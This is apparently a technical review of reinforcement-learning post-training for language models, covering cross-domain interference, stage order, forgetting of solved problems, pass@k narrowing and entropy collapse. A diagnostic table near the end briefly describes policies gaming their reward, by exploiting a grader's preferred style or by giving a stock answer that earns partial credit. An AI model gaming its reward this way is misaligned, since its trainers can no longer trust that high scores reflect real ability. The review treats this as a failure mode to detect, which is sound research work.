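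Like Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which contains far more maths, code and science than logic grids. They did not test this on a model with different pretraining data, but their pass@k results are consistent with it. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained model at 64 attempts per problem, so training had mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. On logic grid puzzles, training extended the range of problems the model could solve.

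Training on one category can also change the length of answers in another. When the model was trained on one category at a time, its answers became shorter on code, logic and tables and longer on maths and science. When it was trained on the mixture of categories, its logic answers became longer at first and then shorter.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time in *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate and check reasoning problems. Training on games raised accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 45.6%, and on a group of visual and spatial tasks written as text from 11.6% to 24.7%. This transfer is surprising because the model hardly learned the games. Its training reward levelled off early, and in a related experiment its accuracy on a game held out of training rose only from zero to 3.3%.

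Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that training on games teaches a general skill of satisfying constraints. The gain in algebra could instead come from learning the answer format. Their reward gave 1.0 for a correct answer and a further 0.2 for the right format, and the reward jumped early in training as the model learned the format. If the starting model had lost marks in algebra through badly formatted answers, training on almost anything with that bonus would have raised its algebra score. A control run that rewarded only the format would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

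Their matrix has results in 16 of its 32 cells. Thirteen are gains and three are losses. The largest loss is 2.3 points, on abstract pattern puzzles after algebra training. This is good evidence that transfer is common, but the missing results may include larger losses.

### Why the effects do not add up

*Can One Domain Help Others?* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on maths, code and puzzles, separately and in combination. The first row below gives the starting scores, and the other rows give the changes from them in percentage points.

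| Training data | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting score) | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Maths | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
| Maths and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |
| Maths and code | +24.7 | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| Puzzles and code | +9.6 | +7.4 | +46.1 |
| All three | +27.3 | +6.2 | +40.7 |

(The code figure in the last row follows from the paper's overall average.)

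Adding the separate effects of training on maths and on puzzles predicts a gain of 0.7 points in code, but training on both together led to a loss of 22.6 points. The loss disappeared when code was added to the mixture.

The matrix also depends on which data are included in the maths set. Here, the set combined competition problems with Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training on the competition problems alone raised HumanEval from 70.1 to 82.0 but lowered MBPP, another coding test, from 64.8 to 39.2. Training on Countdown alone lowered HumanEval to 23.8 and MBPP to 35.4. Training on both gave scores of 66.5 and 62.0, an average loss of 3.2 points, which is much smaller than the changes from training on either one alone.

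Code training raised puzzle accuracy by 13.5 points, but the gain came entirely from one of two tests. Accuracy on logic grids rose from 0.3% to 31.2%, while accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.5% on the grids before any such training, so the base model's near-zero score probably reflects trouble with the instructions or the answer format more than an inability to reason about grids.

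Format can also produce apparent losses. After training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the base model scored 51.8 on MBPP with the prompt template used in training (the fixed text around each question), 64.4 with a second template and 3.0 with a third. The starting model had scored 64.8. These results make a pure loss of coding skill less likely, but the comparison is incomplete without the starting model's scores under all three templates. After the same training, changing the template cut the instruction-tuned model's MATH500 score from 73.2 to 1.8. When a matrix shows a large loss, repeating the test with another template and reading some of the failed answers can help show whether format is responsible.

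### The effect of order

Many developers train on categories in stages, so they have to choose an order. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, science and logic in all six orders, and also on a mixture of the three.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic → maths → science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Logic → science → maths | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 |
| Maths → logic → science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 |
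| Maths → science → logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Science → logic → maths | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 |
| Science → maths → logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| Each category alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |

Training on maths after science seemed to make the model forget science. The final science score was about 30% or lower whenever maths came after science, and at least 35.9% when maths came first. In a two-stage version, training on maths after science lowered the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, roughly the level of guessing. The model may have lost some of its ability in science, or maths training may have taught it to give answers that were not one of the four options. Counting the invalid answers would distinguish the two explanations.

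Earlier training on other categories seems to have made logic harder to learn. Forgetting can't explain the logic scores, because those in the lowest two-thirds of the range come mostly from runs that trained on logic late, and the score of 63.8% comes from a run that trained on it last. In two-stage runs, training on science first lowered the logic score by 7.6 points and training on maths first lowered it by 0.3, but training on science and then maths before logic lowered it by 24.3. One possible cause is that entropy fell over the first two stages, which would leave fewer usable groups for logic. Yang and colleagues do not offer a detailed mechanism.

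The logic test has 700 questions, so sampling error is under two points, far too small to explain the gap between 87.3% and 63.8%. But the paper gives only one score per order, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. The advantage of mixing over logic-only training is also uncertain, because the logic-only model scored 88.1% in this evaluation but 97.7% in the training log, and the mixed model's 95.4% lies between the two.

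### Where the interference sits

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, looked for the cause inside the model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already produced long chains of reasoning, on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The maths score reached 66.5 after the maths stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. The code score fell by about two points over the later stages, and the question answering score did not fall.

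During a separate run on a mixture, the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients for the whole model stayed near zero. A cosine of zero means that a very small step for one category leaves the other's objective unchanged, so there was no sign of conflict at this level. Individual modules showed consistent conflict or agreement, but the values were small.

Training on each category alone left between 77% and 89% of the weights almost unchanged. For every pair of categories, the neurons that changed most (the top tenth in each layer) overlapped by less than 19%, measured as a share of all the neurons in either set. Two random tenths would overlap by about 5%, so the categories shared more changes than chance would produce, but most of their large changes were in different neurons.

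The overlap was much higher for the neurons that were most active when the model answered questions. It was 0.515 between maths and question answering, and 0.26 to 0.30 between creative writing and the other categories. Question-answering training can therefore damage maths by changing neurons that maths uses, even if maths training barely changed them. Among neurons that training on both categories changed heavily, the changes tended to point in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. For code and maths, which helped each other, the changes mostly pointed in similar directions throughout.

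To explain how nearly perpendicular gradients can coexist with serious damage, Ding and colleagues write the change in the loss for category $A$ after an update $\delta_B$ from category $B$ as

$$\Delta L_A = g_A^\top \delta_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_B^\top \bar H_A\, \delta_B$$

Here $g_A$ is the slope of $A$'s loss before the update, and $\bar H_A$ is the curvature of that loss, averaged along the path. At the end of maths training the slope should be small, so the increase in loss depends mainly on curvature. With zero slope, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 in a direction with curvature 10, and by 0.0005 in a direction with curvature 0.1.

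The formula also allows one-way interference, because the maths loss may curve steeply along the question-answering update while the question-answering loss is flat along the maths update. The cosine between gradients is symmetric, so it cannot capture this. When the team trained on question answering before maths, the final question-answering score was 63.0, close to the 63.3 of a model trained on question answering alone.

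They then tested this explanation by undoing part of the damage. They scored each neuron on its activity in both categories, how much it changed during question-answering training, and how far that change opposed the earlier one from maths training. Resetting the top 1.3% of neurons to their values before question-answering training recovered 20% of the lost maths accuracy, while resetting a random set of the same size recovered none. A larger reset, covering 9.8% of units and including parts of the attention layers, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points.

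This shows more directly than the overlap measurements that a small part of the update caused much of the damage. The evidence that the three-part score identifies the right neurons is weaker. Choosing neurons by activity alone, with the same number from each layer, also recovered 20%, and the accuracy results include no random control for the larger reset.

The evidence for curvature is mixed. At the end of maths training, the curvature of the maths objective along the reset direction was 4.5 to 7.4 times that along random directions. By the end of question-answering training, the curvature along the reset direction was negative. The formula requires the average curvature over the whole path, which the team did not measure.

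More training repaired the damage better than resetting neurons. Another 135 steps on maths alone raised the final model's maths score from 57.7 to 66.0, while creative writing lost 0.6 points and the other two categories rose slightly. This quick recovery suggests that the later stages had suppressed the skill more than erased it. The repaired model averaged 66.4 over the four categories, compared with 65.6 for a model trained on a mixture from the start, but a gap this small between single runs could be chance.

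### Several rewards for the same answer

Interference can also occur between parts of a reward, for example when the same answer earns points for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a simple rule for a small update with step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Cov}(r_m, s)\right]$$

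Here $r_m$ is one component, $s$ is the combined score, and the covariance is over the policy's answers to a prompt $x$. A component improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to score well on that component.

Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.10 with brevity, because correct answers tend to be longer. If both have a weight of 0.5, the covariance of accuracy with the total reward is $0.5 \times 0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.10 = +0.075$, so accuracy rises. If accuracy has a weight of 0.2 and brevity 0.8, the covariance is −0.03, so accuracy falls while the total reward rises. These covariances change as the policy changes, so a component can improve early in a run and decline later.

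Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly all of them while brevity and clarity improved. On Qwen3-1.7B, only fixed linear weights caused this problem. Their remedy raises a component's weight when its covariance drops below a target. On MATH-500, it reduced the fall in accuracy from 14.9 points under linear weights to 10.1 points. No answer receives both a maths reward and a code reward, so the rule does not carry over directly to separate categories, which can interfere with each other only through the model's shared parameters.

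### Why the studies disagree

Cheng and colleagues found that training on their mixture matched or exceeded training on each category alone, with little apparent interference. Other teams report losses, but often relative to a different baseline. The table compares single-category models with mixed models in the three experiments with exact scores.

| Starting model | Category | Trained alone | Trained in a mixture |
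| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Maths | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| | Code | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| | Puzzles | 62.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| | Science | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| | Logic | 88.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Maths | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| | Code | 52.7 | 48.6 |
| | Question answering | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| | Creative writing | 86.2 | 87.0 |

Mixing usually lowered a category's score by four points or less, and sometimes raised it. In the first and third experiments, which also include comparable starting scores, every category in the mixture finished above its starting score. The severe losses were in categories that the training data left out, such as code in the maths-and-puzzles run, or that the model had trained on in an earlier stage. The fall in Indian-language reading at Gnani.AI fits this pattern.

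The 12-point loss in puzzles is the exception, and training length may explain it. *Can One Domain Help Others?* specified 25 passes over the data for puzzle-only training, but used its maths settings, with 12 passes and batches twice as large, whenever the mixture included maths. The model therefore trained on each puzzle about half as many times, which would lower the score even without interference. In the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment, scores on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which made up much of that category, were higher in the mixture than alone.

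The training budget also matters for the Guru result. The mixed run used the same 3,000 examples per category as the single-category runs, for a total of 18,000. If the total had been fixed at 3,000, each category would have had only 500 examples. The result therefore supports adding categories when the budget grows with them.

With longer training, gains in other categories can also turn into losses. When Cheng and colleagues trained on harder maths problems for 200 steps, the model scored 73.1 on HumanEval, compared with 82.3 after training on unfiltered maths. The drop appeared only after about 100 steps. In their main experiment, they kept the checkpoint with the best average score, which tends to come before such a collapse. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training the instruction-tuned model on logic grids first raised its Countdown score from 24.4, then lowered it to 2.5.

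The effect of training on the same data clearly depends on the starting model. After code training in that study, MATH500 scores fell from 56.4 to 50.8 for the base model but rose from 69.0 to 72.0 for the instruction-tuned one. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1. Ding and colleagues found that maths training raised question-answering scores by 8.3 points for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and by 0.1 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

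But the starting model cannot explain every disagreement. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, maths training brought Qwen2.5-7B-Base to about 20% on logic grids, while two maths-trained models from the same base scored 1% or less on the grids that Cheng and colleagues generated. The studies used different puzzles, scoring rules and prompts, and any of these could affect the scores more than the skill the tests share.

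Noise accounts for many of the smaller differences. *Can One Domain Help Others?* reports an AIME 2024 score of 20 for a puzzle-trained model in one table and 10 for the same model in another. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of three problems. Few of these experiments included repeated training runs, so gaps of one to four points between a specialist and a mixed model are weak evidence in either direction. Noise in the test questions is much too small to explain losses of 20 points.

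The two studies of order also contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that later maths training damaged science, while later science training left maths intact. Ding and colleagues found the reverse with question answering in place of science, though the two cover similar academic subjects. Their starting model could already reason at length, and one grader checked boxed answers in both categories, so a change in answer format is less likely to have caused the loss they saw. Neither result is a safe basis for choosing the order of stages in another run until someone repeats both orders on both models with the same graders.

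## Problems solved earlier in training and lost later

A category's score can hide losses, just as the overall average can. If a model solves 60 of the 100 problems in a category before training and 66 afterwards, it may still fail some of the 60 it solved before.

| | Solved after | Not solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved before | 50 | 10 |
| Not solved before | 16 | 24 |

The score rose by 6 points because the model solved 16 problems it had previously failed and failed 10 it had previously solved. It would have risen by the same amount with 6 gains and no losses, or with 40 gains and 34 losses. McNemar's test compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so it can't show whether the 10 losses are real.

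*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that losses of factual knowledge matter however the overall score changes, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. This argument is weaker for maths problems, because each problem usually matters only as a sample of a skill.

Researchers counted such losses in image classifiers long before they did so in language models. Toneva and colleagues recorded a "forgetting event" each time a network classified a training image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next. They noticed that mislabelled images tended to have more of these events, and Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, found the same pattern when they deliberately corrupted labels. By analogy, if a model keeps switching between right and wrong answers to a prompt, the reference answer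 may be worth checking for errors.

### Counting solved problems across checkpoints

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 13 published reasoning models with the model it was trained from. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The paper's Lost Score is the percentage of all questions that the starting model answered correctly and the trained model answered wrongly.

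Models' Lost Scores, averaged over three benchmarks, ranged from 6.1% to 16.0%. OpenR1-7B improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but lost 9.2% of the questions, so it must have gained 23.3% of them. The model with the highest average Lost Score fell in accuracy on all three benchmarks, so its ordinary scores already showed a problem.

To follow losses within a run, Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 maths problems, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. They saved eight checkpoints per run. The Ever Correct Score is the percentage of questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly, and the Temporal Forgetting Score is the part of it that the final checkpoint got wrong:

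$$P_{\text{TFS}} = P_{\text{ECS}} - P_{\text{final}}$$

The GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B had these results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | Final checkpoint | Ever correct | Forgetting score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OlympiadBench | 22.1 | 39.7 | 58.7 | 19.0 |
| MATH-500 | 53.2 | 73.8 | 89.6 | 15.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.8 | 33.8 | 74.7 | 40.9 |

Across all runs on these benchmarks, the forgetting score ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. The highest score came from supervised fine-tuning, and the GRPO runs reached at most 45.5%. The abstract describes this range as a share of final errors, but the score is defined as a share of all questions. The 15.8% of MATH-500 questions counted as forgotten make up 60% of that model's final errors.

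### How much forgetting chance produces

These scores can be high even if training changes nothing. If a policy solves a problem with constant probability $p$ and answers once at each of $m$ checkpoints, the problem counts as forgotten when the last answer is wrong and at least one earlier answer is right. The probability of this is

$$(1-p)\left[1 - (1-p)^{m-1}\right]$$

With a constant success rate of 50% and ten checkpoints, this comes to 49.9%. Saving more checkpoints also raises the score for hard problems:

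| Constant success rate | 2 checkpoints | 8 checkpoints | 50 checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 29% | 87% |
| 20% | 16% | 63% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Greedy decoding does not remove this problem. It makes one checkpoint give the same answer every time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can change which token is chosen and everything after it. Greedy answers to a problem of medium difficulty can therefore vary across checkpoints much like random samples.

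The GPQA results are the least convincing, because each question has four options. A model that guessed independently at eight checkpoints would have an Ever Correct Score of 90% and a forgetting score of 65%. The highest reported forgetting score, 56.1%, is lower than this and came from a model with a final accuracy of 25.3%, about the level of guessing.

Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these lucky answers. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, then $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of its answers are lucky guesses, and the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is about

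$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the models Li and colleagues examined, rose from 35.4% to 36.9% on GPQA with a Lost Score of 15.7%. By the formula, chance accounts for 13.6 points of that loss, assuming that a question's difficulty before training is unrelated to its difficulty afterward. If the model could reliably answer exactly the same questions both times and made fresh guesses on the rest, chance would account for about 16%, which is the whole loss. If the model repeats its old guesses, chance losses will be lower than either calculation suggests.

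Harmon and colleagues used this correction to compare nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training, on 12 benchmarks. When reasoning training started from a base model, they found large gains in maths and logic and generally little forgetting, though forgetting was moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. They pooled reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning because the two behaved similarly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The correction also adjusts only for blind guessing, not for problems that the model can work out half the time.

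Li and colleagues have better evidence of real change from another experiment, where they drew 64 answers per problem from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. Spreading the answers over eight checkpoints solved more problems than taking them all from the last one, with gains of over 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. If every problem had kept the same success rate throughout, spreading the answers would have made no difference. But the 19 points represent only about six problems, and the earlier checkpoints may just have given more varied answers. Taking all 64 answers from one early checkpoint would help test whether variety explains the gain.

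Sampling several answers per problem at each checkpoint makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose a problem counts as learned if at least seven of eight answers are right at some checkpoint, and as lost if at most one of eight is right at the last checkpoint. Over ten checkpoints, a problem with a constant 50% success rate will meet both conditions about 1% of the time.

When a team can sample only one answer per checkpoint, requiring a minimum number of correct checkpoints before counting a problem as forgotten reduces false alarms. For the same problem, requiring three correct checkpoints in a row, followed by wrong answers at the last three, lowers the false-alarm rate from 50% to 4.6%. This calculation treats checkpoints as independent, but neighbouring ones often aren't. A team can measure the chance level directly by evaluating one checkpoint ten times with fresh samples and calculating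 the forgetting score as if the results came from ten checkpoints.

If a team selects a group of problems for their good results, the group needs a fresh baseline, as with difficulty labels. Liu and colleagues had one for their retired bug-fixing tasks.

### Reviewing problems that the policy has solved

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tried to prevent a model from losing solved problems during training. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on 123,000 reasoning problems with eight rollouts per prompt. They call a prompt mastered when all of its rollouts are correct. A mastered prompt contributes no update in GRPO, but updates from other prompts can still lower its success rate. Once some of its rollouts fail, GRPO can use it to correct the policy again, but only if the prompt returns to the batch.

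The team's method, ReMind, brings mastered prompts back through a queue:

1. When all eight rollouts for a fresh prompt are correct, the prompt enters the queue with a probability of 25%.
2. Every fifth step, the prompts at the front of the queue replace up to 10% of the batch, and the current policy generates new rollouts for them.
3. A prompt with eight correct rollouts leaves the queue. Any other prompt contributes to the update as usual and returns to the back.

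Reviews account for about 2% of training prompts and do not increase the number of rollouts per step.

Qin and colleagues counted the validation problems that the policy had solved earlier in training but currently got wrong. By the end of training, this count was about 190 with GRPO and 155 with ReMind. Each run had solved about 500 problems at least once, so ReMind's reviews do not seem to have kept the policy from solving new problems.

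The fall from 190 to 155 is weaker evidence of better retention than it looks. The number of problems lost is the number ever solved minus the number currently solved, so if two runs have solved the same number of problems at least once, the run with fewer losses is also the one with higher accuracy. The number ever solved never falls and can grow with each evaluation, so when accuracy levels off, the loss count will keep rising even if results vary only by chance. Qin and colleagues observed this pattern with GRPO after about 100 steps.

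Of 1,275 reviews of mastered prompts, 269 (21%) included at least one wrong answer. These errors need not reflect forgetting, because a model with a constant 97% success rate on a prompt would get at least one of eight answers wrong 22% of the time.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence that models lose problems they had solved. Starting from one checkpoint, the team reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, then checked how many still had 16 correct rollouts out of 16. Fewer did when review was delayed, and the gap grew with the delay. Luck in the original selection affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference.

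The team also ran 64 rollouts on each of 700 validation problems. After GRPO, 13.0% of the problems had a lower success rate than under the starting model, compared with 10.0% after ReMind. These figures count any decrease, and a problem whose true success rate stayed at 50% would show a decrease by chance about 46% of the time. Complete losses are more informative. Of the 292 problems that the starting model solved sometimes but at most half the time, 32 were completely lost after GRPO and 20 after ReMind. With numbers this small, the difference between the methods could be partly due to chance.

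ReMind also raised average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks, but much of the gain came from seeing prompts again at all:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO with review of random mastered prompts | 62.40 |
| GRPO with review of any earlier prompts, chosen at random | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06 |

Random review of earlier prompts provided 70% of the improvement. Limiting that review to mastered prompts gave a slightly lower score, though it should have helped if retaining those prompts were the main cause of the improvement. Three further ReMind runs averaged between 64.16 and 64.21, so its result is stable, but the other methods had only one run each.

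### Entering and leaving the solvable set

A model that now fails a problem on its first try may still solve it on the tenth. To find the problems a model can no longer solve even with many tries, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) drew 256 answers per problem and counted a problem as solvable if at least one was correct (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs (passes over the data), using a plain policy-gradient method with rewards of +1 and −1.

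Early in training, some problems outside the starting model's solvable set entered it:

| Benchmark | Unsolved by the starting model | Of these, solvable at epoch 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| MinervaMath | 57 | 18 (32%) |
| OlympiadBench | 193 | 47 (24%) |
| Total | 265 | 70 (26%) |

By epoch 20, the model could solve only 38 of the 265 problems that the starting model could not. It could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could, for a net loss of 114 problems out of 976. Pass@256 fell from 80.9% to 72.4% on MinervaMath, from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench, and from 53.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025, where the difference is one problem. The counts do not match the scores exactly, since the counts imply that the starting model solved 71% of OlympiadBench rather than 78.5%.

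Chance alone would produce about as many entries as exits, because a rare success is equally likely to appear in either evaluation. This run had 152 exits and 38 entries, for which McNemar's test gives a $z$ of 8.3, so sampling noise cannot explain the net narrowing.

Chen and colleagues also tested individual problems. If a problem has $c$ correct answers at one checkpoint and none at the other, the probability that an unchanged policy would put all of them at that particular checkpoint is

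$$P(c) = \binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer and 3% for five. At epoch 20, 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct answers under the starting model, but only three of the newly solvable ones had at least five at the end. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that training made new problems solvable.

Chen and colleagues also note that 68 problems entered the set at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but this can happen without any change in the success rate. A problem with a constant success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of no correct answers from the starting model and a 63% chance of at least one at each later evaluation. Sampling another 256 answers from the starting model would remove many of these false entries.

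### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Pass@1 and pass@256 depend on different problems. If the success rate on a problem is $p$, pass@256 is $1 - (1-p)^{256}$, which is close to 1 once $p$ exceeds about 2%. Take two hypothetical problems, an easier one that improves and a hard one that gets worse:

| | Success rate before | Success rate after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
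| Easier problem | 30% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard problem | 2% | 0.1% | 99% | 23% |
| Average | 16% | 40% | 100% | 61% |

The easier problem determines nearly all of the change in pass@1, and the hard one determines nearly all of the change in pass@256.

Chen and colleagues argue that most updates in ordinary training are of the first kind. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, so its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on it can raise pass@1 but adds almost nothing to pass@256. It also shifts the policy toward the solutions it already samples most often, which can reduce the probability of the unusual approaches that hard problems sometimes need. In their run, the share of training weight on prompts with seven or eight successes grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

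The averages for MinervaMath and OlympiadBench show how little the later epochs achieved:

| | Starting model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 37.7 |
| Pass@256 | 79.7 | 75.2 | 70.6 |

To test the explanation, the team tried stopping training early and leaving out prompts that the policy already solved. They also tried a weighting scheme, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives the most weight to prompts with no successes in eight attempts and drops those with four or more. All the trained models in the next table used a variant of the algorithm that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones.

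| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 20 epochs, all prompts | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| 5 epochs, all prompts | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 20 epochs, without prompts solved six or more times in eight | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

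All three changes kept more of the starting model's pass@256 but gave lower pass@1. The lower pass@1 is a disadvantage for a product that shows one answer, but keeping rare correct answers helps a system that can check many candidates or a model due for more reinforcement learning.

The table does not establish the cause, because early stopping and leaving out prompts also reduce the total amount of training. A more direct experiment restricted updates to prompts with a particular number of successes. Training only on prompts with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting level on the harder benchmarks, while training on prompts with more successes tended to lower it. With rewards of +1 and −1, a group of eight wrong answers still gives an update, which makes those answers less likely. Standard GRPO gives no update for such a group, so selecting harder prompts is not enough to reproduce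 this result with it.

Each of these methods had a single run on one 7-billion-parameter model. The hard-problem experiments that Nguyen and colleagues explained by primacy bias support the same conclusion, because training on hard problems preserved more of pass@128 than training on the full dataset did.

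## Collapse, overfitting and misdirected rewards in a single category

Finding lost problems takes many saved answers per checkpoint, but teams usually notice trouble in a category earlier, from the measurements they log at every step. The table lists common patterns in those logs for a single category.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward rises, but the probe-set score stays flat | The policy is memorizing training prompts or learning something that does not carry over to new ones | Score a sample of training prompts and the probe set with the same grader and sampling settings | The probe set may be too small to show a gain, or already near its maximum score |
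| Reward and entropy fall together | The policy has settled too early on poor answers | Compare several rollouts for the same prompt | Entropy also falls in healthy runs, and a shift to harder prompts lowers the reward |
| Reward rises while answers change oddly in length or wording | The grader favours a style | Read the top-scoring answers and score them with an independent grader | Longer answers can reflect better reasoning |
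| Reward stays flat and nearly all prompts are zero-gradient | The prompts are too easy or too hard, or the grader is broken | Separate all-right from all-wrong prompts, then run known correct answers through the grader | If the log averages rewards after filtering, it can miss real progress |
| Many rollouts earn exactly the same partial reward | A stock answer collects partial credit | Read the rollouts with that reward | Rewards with only a few possible values always cluster |

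### Falling entropy

While Verma was training a search agent, its entropy fell steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Reinforcement learning tends to cause this because it makes successful answers more likely and the alternatives less likely. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes how GRPO training can stall when rollouts become too similar.

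But entropy also falls when a policy becomes confident in something useful. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents on tasks with 75 or more rounds of tool use, therefore uses "premature entropy collapse" only for a sharp fall while the reward is still below the level it could eventually reach. That level is unknown during a run, so the diagnosis is partly a guess. When the team detected a collapse, it resumed from the last checkpoint before the drop with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

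Two preliminary runs in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provide some evidence that early entropy collapse hurts performance. They differed in the size of the entropy bonus, and the run with the larger bonus kept its entropy higher and scored better on the test benchmarks.

The healthy level of entropy varies with the algorithm and the category. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO tends to lose entropy, while DAPO and another variant, GSPO, tend to preserve it. A strict data format also leaves the model fewer choices than an essay does, so a change in the mixture of categories can move average entropy just as it moves average reward. It is more useful to compare a category's current entropy with its own earlier values.

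### A deliberate overfitting test

Some collapses happen long after the reward seems to have settled. To provoke them, Liu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model repeatedly on only 160 bug-fixing tasks. The starting model had solved each task at least once in four attempts, so a sound training system should learn nearly all of them and keep solving them. Each update used 32 tasks with five rollouts each, so an epoch took five updates.

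The team first adapted two public recipes: SkyRL, which waits for all rollouts to finish before each update, and Prime-RL, which is asynchronous. It then built its own recipe by fixing one source of failure after another.

| Recipe | Reward on the 160 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| SkyRL | Reached about 70%, then became unstable |
| Prime-RL | Reached about 70%, then collapsed by epoch 11 |
| Reward only for valid, completed rollouts | Levelled off at 74.5%, then began to collapse at epoch 42 |
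| The same, with a check of the model's raw output | Held around 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| The same, with fixes to the training system | 93.0% over epochs 100–150 and 95.8% over epochs 200–230 |

Epoch 42 is about update 210, so a team that stopped at update 200 would have seen only a stable plateau.

The early recipes rewarded mistakes that other software had corrected. When the model wrote a malformed command, the program running the agent could return a hint and let it try again. If the rollout then succeeded, GRPO reinforced the malformed command along with the rest of the rollout. Giving zero reward to rollouts with invalid commands removed much of this problem, but the software checked commands only after a parser had cleaned them up, so six of the 13 kinds of malformed output the team tested still passed. Checking the raw output instead prevented the collapse.

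The remaining fixes were to the system that generates rollouts. The team matched numerical precision between the generating and training software, rebuilt the model's cached state after every weight update, and spread the work more evenly so that fewer rollouts became stale. These fixes weren't enough by themselves, since Prime-RL's recipe and the variant without the raw-output check still collapsed when the team reran them with the fixes in place. Most of the paper's comparisons use one run per setting, so the evidence that the complete recipe works is stronger than the evidence for each part's contribution.

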